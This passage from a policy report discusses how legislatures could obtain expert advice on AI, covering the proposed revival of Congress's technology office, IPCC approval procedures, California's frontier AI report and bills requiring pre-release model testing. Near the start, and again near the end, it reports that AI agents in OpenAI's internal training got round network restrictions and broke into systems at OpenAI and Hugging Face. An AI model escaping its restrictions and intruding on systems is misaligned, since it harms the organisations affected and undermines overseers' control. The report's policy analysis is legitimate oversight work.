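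Even so, the panel reached the strong conclusion that nobody can yet guarantee control of the most advanced systems. Sceptics and worried scientists can both accept this because it describes what science has not established and doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is. A legislator deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost would still need that estimate.

The panel can also publish thematic briefs between its annual reports, with less scientific review. The first, published on 21 September, covered an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of its systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues,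 2026) reports that the panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

The brief appeared about two months after the audit, far sooner than an academic study would have. Rosenbacke and colleagues relied on it in a paper the following month, an early sign that outside researchers find the panel useful. They also argue that independent evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything. That is true of the panel, but also of any adviser that leaves decisions to politicians.

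The panel sent its first report to the governments of all 193 member states. Most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A public UN report may therefore be the best independent evidence available to many parliaments, although it was not written to answer their questions.

### What happens when governments approve every line

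The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control than the UN's AI panel does, but only over part of its work. Governments help to define the questions and comment on drafts, while scientists write the chapters that assess the research. At the end, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers with the scientists, sentence by sentence, until everyone agrees. The scientists can reject wording that contradicts the chapters. Governments then accept the chapters as a whole.

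The procedure is meant to make governments accept the findings as their own without letting them invent any. *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach and colleagues, compared successive drafts and found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer. Much of the government pressure therefore adds explanation and qualification, which alarms scientists less than deletion but does not help a legislator with ten minutes to read.

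Governments also delete material, especially findings that could affect negotiations. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, they removed charts from a summary that grouped countries' emissions by income. Some middle-income countries feared that rivals would use the charts to demand larger emissions cuts from them. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had removed most of his section of the summary, and suggested that the summary had become the policymakers' own work.

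The material stayed in the underlying report, so specialists could see what the governments had taken out of the summary. Keeping the chapters under the scientists' control therefore limits the damage to credibility. But the removal mainly affects readers who rely on the summary, including most legislators.

Scientists' professional norms, as well as political approval, can make reports cautious. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists have often underestimated changes because these norms reward restraint. A panel without government delegates could have the same tendency, particularly if it requires broad consensus for every finding, as the UN's AI panel does.

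The benefits of government approval have limits too. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at a UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. Their approval made it harder for them to deny having played a part in the report, but it did not commit them to supporting it in public or acting on it.

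The procedure would also be slow for AI. IPCC assessment cycles last six or seven years, mostly because of the scientific work and several rounds of review, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. Requiring consensus would let the United States and China, which together hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, veto any sentence about their own companies.

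Even a successful approval session would not make the report accountable to legislatures, because the delegates represent governments. A member of an opposition party has no more say over the IPCC's summary than over the British institute's letter to the prime minister.

### California's experts and a state law

Experts who work for an executive can still help a legislature if it has a bill ready. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to study how the state should govern frontier AI. They published a draft for comment in March 2025 and the final version in June. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers,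 incident reporting and independent evaluation, but did not endorse a particular bill. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, drew on the report for a new one, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not require independent audits. Because the experts answered to the governor, their report gave Wiener evidence about what Newsom might accept as well as about which policies the research supported. Nobody can say how much each of these shaped the law, and the group had no continuing role in checking whether the new rules worked.

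## How could an AI advisory body for legislators be designed?

On 29 October 2026, five members of the House introduced H.R. 10946, a bill to reopen OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. OTA had few defenders because it had few users. Any member of Congress could ask the new office for help, which should give it more users. But the bill provides no money, and some of its new rules could make the office's advice worse.

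### The bill to revive OTA

The sponsors are four Democrats, Mark Takano, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. Casten says in *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026) that he can judge energy technologies himself but not cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Foster is a physicist and Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI, so at least two of the five need the office less than almost anyone else in Congress. The sponsors' support shows that technically trained members see a gap, but not that the other 530 members would use the office.

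Earlier attempts failed. Rush Holt, another physicist, campaigned in the House for OTA's return in the 2000s, according to the American Physical Society. Takano and Foster introduced the first version of the present bill in September 2019 (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2019), and Takano tried again in 2022 and 2023. Thom Tillis, the Republican senator now holding up the vote on GAO's new head, sponsored the Senate versions of 2019 and 2023. *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and Knowledge*, from the Office of Sen. Ben Ray Luján, announced the 2023 version. The House version that year began with four Democratic backers and no Republicans, so Obernolte's support is new.

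Congress could also reopen OTA without a new law, because the 1972 Act is still in force and the office lacks only funding. Takano (2024) reminded House appropriators that $6 million for the office had been dropped from the 2020 budget. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

The table compares the new bill's main clauses, as MeriTalk describes them, with the 1972 Act and the bill's earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023).

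| Subject | 1972 Act | 2023 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal assessments | Committee chairmen, the Board or the director could start one | Any member could ask the Board for one | The Board sets priorities and approves major assessments |
| Quick help | No provision | Any member could ask, with no deadline | Members and committees get an answer within 14 days, without Board approval |
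| Balance between parties | No rule | Equal numbers of assessments for each party, where practicable | The same aim, with a public count every year |
| Looking ahead | Early indications of good and bad effects | A "forward-looking" approach | A duty to scan for emerging issues |
| Visiting experts | The office could hire outside people | Temporary posts for people on leave from universities, companies or research bodies | Posts of up to one year, with measures against conflicts of interest |
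| Publication | Optional | Compulsory for completed analyses | Compulsory for completed assessments |

Under the 1972 Act, the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore, both normally from the majority, formally appointed the whole Board. Under the 2023 bill, both parties' leaders in each chamber would have appointed the Board jointly. The bill would also have required the Board to hold an annual meeting at which any member could propose subjects, an easy way to reach people outside the few committees that used OTA.

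The scanning duty would fill a gap that the 2019 review of Congress's advisers found, and revive the early-warning purpose that OTA mostly lost. The new office would also have to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. This requirement addresses the 1995 complaint about duplication, but coordination will be harder now that GAO writes technology assessments and does some scanning itself.

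The bill specifies no funding, and supporters most recently asked for $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. That is 28% of what OTA received in 1995, before adjusting for inflation. It would pay for 30 employees if each cost $200,000 a year with overheads.

FedScoop also pointed out that Congress had only about two months to pass the bill. If it hasn't become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Four of the five sponsors belong to the incoming majority, which may help them get a hearing. Even if the bill becomes law, the office can't open until Congress separately approves the money for it.

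### Fast answers, party counts and visiting experts

Britain's POST gives outside reviewers ten working days to comment on a finished draft. An analyst at the new office would have the same amount of time, fourteen calendar days, to research, write and check a quick answer, so most quick answers would reach members without outside review.

Members may not treat those answers as provisional. Ashton Carter's 1984 paper on missile defence had no advisory panel and did not need the Board's approval, yet commentators cited it as OTA's verdict. Legislators could mistake a quick answer for the office's verdict in the same way if a member read it out before a vote. The office could reduce the risk by separating published research from its own estimates in each answer and having a second analyst check it. It could also publish its answers about a bill a few days after sending them, so that both parties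 had the same document. Some members would then ask less freely than they ask the Congressional Research Service, which keeps its answers confidential.

The law's two-week deadline for answering members' questions may also crowd out longer studies. If each of the 535 members asked two questions a year, 30 employees would have to answer about 36 each. That is feasible, since the Research Service handles about 100 requests per employee. But the law would set no deadline for assessments, so a director short of staff would delay them. GAO's former head similarly planned to protect legally required work when he faced a large cut.

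The party count has a different problem, which is that the parties may request different numbers of assessments. Suppose Democrats ask for 30, Republicans ask for 10, and the office can carry out 12. An equal split would give each party six, so the office would accept 60% of Republican requests and 20% of Democratic ones. If Republicans asked for only two, a strict rule would limit Democrats to two as well, and either party could stop the office's work by requesting nothing. The bill requires balance only as far as practicable, so a sensible director could avoid that result, but the published count would still create pressure to keep the numbers equal.

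Equal numbers of requests from each party also don't guarantee balanced findings. Six studies for each party could all favour one party's policies if the evidence pointed that way. A director worried about appearing biased might then try to balance the findings too, giving weak arguments as much space as strong ones. Joint requests don't belong to either party's count, although advice that both parties want is the most likely to survive a change of majority. A better rule would put joint requests first and guarantee each party a minimum number of studies.

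One-year posts would bring in people with up-to-date knowledge of a fast-changing field. But an engineer on leave from an AI company could help write advice on a law regulating that company, knowing from the first day that they had a job there to go back to.

OTA's taggants study suggests a way round the difficulty, because manufacturers criticised the work throughout but did not write it. The new office could likewise give its writing posts to people from universities, hospitals and public laboratories, and ask company engineers to review drafts under their own names. It would also have to check the academics for conflicts of interest, since many of them receive company money.

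### The main design choices

H.R. 10946 settles only some of the questions that the founders of an AI advisory body would face. This table gives one workable set of rules, each supported by a case.

| Choice | A workable rule | Effect for legislators | Effect for scientists | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Legislators choose most, staff choose some | Members get help with current bills | Staff can raise neglected subjects | GAO's science team works mainly on requests but can start its own studies |
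| Head | Appointment and removal need votes from both parties | Neither party can install an ally | One angry party can't remove a director over a finding | John Gibbons kept his job after the missile defence dispute |
| Funding | Several years at a time | A new majority has less scope to punish the office | Staff can finish long studies | Germany's parliament hires its institute for five years |
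| Staff | A permanent core that hires specialists | Members keep advisers who know how Congress works | Specialists can contribute without leaving research | OTA hired a contractor for its taggants study |
| Company data and tests | A legal right to evidence, with others running the tests | Members can check what companies tell them | Findings rest on direct evidence | Britain's institute lacks this right, and Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from it |
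| Advice | Options, with the costs of each | Members keep the decision | Nobody has to pretend that evidence settles a question of values | OTA gave three options on taggants |
| Dissent | Signed criticisms in the report | Members learn where experts disagree | Nobody has to endorse an average | The Health Effects Institute publishes its reviewers' criticisms |
| Speed | Early findings first, then a full report | Something arrives before the vote | Reviewers still have time for the final version | Germany's deepfakes study went unpublished for years |

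**Questions.** The right to start a study is of little use if requests and legal duties take nearly all the staff's time, as they do at GAO. A law could reserve a fixed share of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for the director to spend on studies without the Board's permission.

**The head.** A rival draft bill, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a jointly appointed science adviser for Congress with a renewable five-year term. An adviser who can be renewed has a reason to please whoever makes that decision. A single seven-year term would remove that reason and outlast at least three congressional elections. Congress can hardly dismiss GAO's head, but the Board should be able to dismiss a bad director, provided that a majority including both parties agrees and the Board publishes its reasons.

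**Funding.** Congress can fund an advisory body for several years, but a later Congress can take the money back. The Congressional Budget Office is safer because Congress can't do without its work, and an AI adviser could gain a little of that protection if Congress needed its work too. Saxena reports that the draft Great American AI Act would suspend some state laws for three years, after which the suspension would end unless Congress renewed it. Congress could require an assessment from the adviser before voting on renewal, so members would need its work at least once.

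**Staff or contractors.** Permanent staff can answer a question within two weeks, which contractors seldom can, and they remember what went wrong in earlier work. Contractors bring skills the office could never afford to keep on staff. But firms able to test an AI model may also want work from its developer, which is a conflict of interest. The office would need to see a contractor's client list before hiring it and publish any ties to AI developers in the report.

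**Company data and tests.** The 1972 Act gives OTA powers its supporters don't usually mention, including a right to information from executive agencies. A revived OTA could start by asking the Commerce Department for its test results on unreleased models. The department has a poor record of answering Congress, so OTA's Board might have to use its subpoena power.

The 2023 bill kept the Act's ban on running test facilities, but the new office could still pay a university to test a model. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let government evaluators ask developers how much of their AI research happens without human review. Participation would remain voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

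**Options or recommendations.** France's parliamentarians can recommend policies because voters elected them, but unelected analysts are safer presenting options. The 2023 bill would have let members ask how to achieve a goal they had already chosen. Such a study is useful for drafting but covers only one side's aim, so a full assessment should also include options for members who reject that aim. It should put as much effort into comparing the options as into describing the problem, which OTA seldom did.

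**Dissent.** If the body publishes dissents, a lobbyist can cite a single panellist's dissent as if the experts were evenly split. Each report should therefore state how many panellists took each side, their financial interests and what evidence would change their minds. This is more useful to a legislator than a paragraph that every panellist was willing to sign.

**Speed.** The 2023 bill would have let the office share findings from unfinished studies. Under such a rule, German members could have received the legal opinion on deepfakes before it went out of date, with a warning that it was still under review.

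### Rival proposals

Congress could get some of these benefits without reopening OTA. In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, published two draft bills and invited members to sponsor them. One of them, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would give GAO's science team its own legal basis. The team would take requests from members, scan for new technologies and report each year.

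GAO's science team already has staff, outside experts and contacts on many committees, while a new office would start without these. But the team would still share the enemies GAO makes as an auditor. The American Physical Society quotes Takano and Casten's 2019 argument that "CRS summarizes, GAO evaluates, and the OTA anticipates". The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* draws a similar distinction. This distinction is fair to GAO as a whole, but not to its science team, which now also looks ahead.

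The commission's other draft, for a science adviser, resembles the small advisory office that the 2019 review recommended. According to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, the adviser would direct members to the agency best able to answer their questions and do extra research when no agency could. An adviser would cost less than a new OTA and help members who don't know whom to ask, but would add little on subjects such as unreleased AI models, where no agency working for Congress has the evidence.

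A third approach is to hire more experts directly. Specialists on a committee's staff can shape a bill before anyone outside sees it. A chairman will believe them because they share the chairman's aims, but the other party may not believe them for the same reason. An outside adviser would still benefit from more committee staff, because they read its reports and choose the expert witnesses. Wilson (2026) asked House appropriators for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, along with money for eight support agencies to try out AI tools.

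Fellowships are the quickest way to bring technologists into Congress. TechCongress places them in members' offices. Transformer reports that the Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career staff and helps run a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Fellows can explain a technical claim on the day a member hears it. But each works for one office and may soon leave, and the organisations that pay for them may have views of their own.

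Legislators without fellows sometimes rely on company lobbyists instead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), lobbyists for large AI companies have been circulating draft bills in Congress. One would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk on the scale the draft Great American AI Act defines as catastrophic. A fellow could explain that threshold to one member, but an assessment could show every member which dangers fall below it.

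Under Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent verification organisations to assess AI companies and their response to risks, according to WLRN. These organisations might know far more about a company than any congressional analyst, but they would check whether it had managed its risks, not whether Congress had chosen the right law. They would also answer to the Commerce Department, and to the companies if the companies chose and paid them. Congress could make them more useful by requiring them to send their reports to its own adviser.

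In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse for AI evaluations, which could gather results from many testers and show legislators where the tests agreed and what nobody had tested. It would be cheap and would not require another laboratory. But its value would depend on what the testers sent in, and the American testing office has stopped publishing its reports. It would also collect evidence only on what models can do, so someone else would have to work out what each policy would cost.

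Will Rinehart, a technology policy analyst, argues against a stand-alone office. OTA's record gives his argument some support, because OTA was easy to cut and members who had no use for it may have none for its successor. The main argument for a separate office is that it could guarantee both parties an equal say in choosing its head. None of Congress's existing advisers does this, and the lack of such a guarantee can lead to disputes like the current one over GAO's next head. Strengthening GAO's team would give Congress more advice sooner. A separate office would be worth the extra risk if Congress required by law that some decisions wait for its advice.

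### Should the government test models before release?

A recent Senate dispute shows what members lose without quick advice. On 16 September 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He blocked the bill and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could cause more delay, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. An office with a 14-day deadline could have told both senators by 30 September which systems the bill covered.

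A bigger question is whether the government should test models before release. Suppose the Congressional Office of Technology had been open on 10 November 2026, when Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine their most powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the bill, asks the office that day how the bill compares with the alternatives.

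The member would have an answer by 24 November. It could begin with four approaches from the previous six months. These include President Trump's order of 2 June (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026), the FRONTIER Act in July, and the accord on safety controls that Trump and six AI companies signed in September (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

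| Approach | Who examines the model or its maker | Is it compulsory? | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Government agencies, with access for up to 30 days | No | The order creates no power to refuse a release |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Licensed independent organisations | Yes, with duties that grow with the developer's size | The Commerce Secretary can restrict development if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
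| White House accord, 29 September | An outside auditor or evaluator | No | A committee of the company's board sees that staff fix the problem |
| American AI Security Act, 10 November | The NSA, for 30 days with a possible 30 more | Yes | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |

The office could then use existing evidence to assess whether 30 days is long enough. Britain's AI Security Institute published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced it, so a month is enough time to run tests that are ready. But the institute took five months to build its hardest cyberattack test, so the NSA would have to build its tests between reviews.

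Staffing matters as much as the time limit. If developers released 24 covered models and major updates a year, and each review took 30 days, the NSA would be doing about two reviews at a time. If every review needed the extension, it would be doing about four. The bill lets a developer go ahead when the government misses its deadline, so if the NSA had only enough testers for two reviews at a time, models would soon be released unexamined. A member who wanted compulsory testing would need to look at the NSA's budget as well as the bill's wording.

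The analysts should also point out that the bill doesn't cover the months of internal training and testing before a model's release. The member asked only about release and might not have thought to ask about that earlier period. The NSA would check models before release for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That check would have come too late for OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's internal training and tests.

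Deciding whether the NSA would test models better than independent organisations would take more than two weeks. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The office could examine that claim in a formal assessment by comparing what different testers had found in the same models. It would need security clearances for some of its staff and, if companies refused to cooperate, a subpoena from the Board. The panel could include a former NSA tester, engineers from rival developers, someone who runs a hospital's computers and a scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

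Suppose the Board approved a six-month assessment on 15 December 2026. Members of both parties would have voted for it before Democrats took control of Congress in January, so neither party could easily dismiss it as the other's project. By 15 March the office could release early findings on how many reviews the NSA could handle. Outside reviewers would see the full draft in May, and the report would appear on 15 June with any dissents attached.

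The report would set out options and what a legislator would have to believe to prefer each one. For example, testing might delay each release by 30 days, at a cost of $100 million, and prevent half of the disasters that would otherwise cost $10 billion each. Testing would then be worth its cost if more than 2% of releases would otherwise cause such a disaster. If the delay were 60 days and cost twice as much, the threshold would be 4%. Experts could argue in the report about whether the true rate was above or below the threshold, and legislators could decide whose argument they believed.

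Congress might not wait for a full study. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena. Only the 14-day answer would have arrived by then. At OTA's average pace of 26 months, a study requested on 10 November 2026 would appear in January 2029, just after the next Congress had ended. OTA once finished a study in six months, but under an experienced director who already knew the subject, and a new office would first have to hire someone like that.
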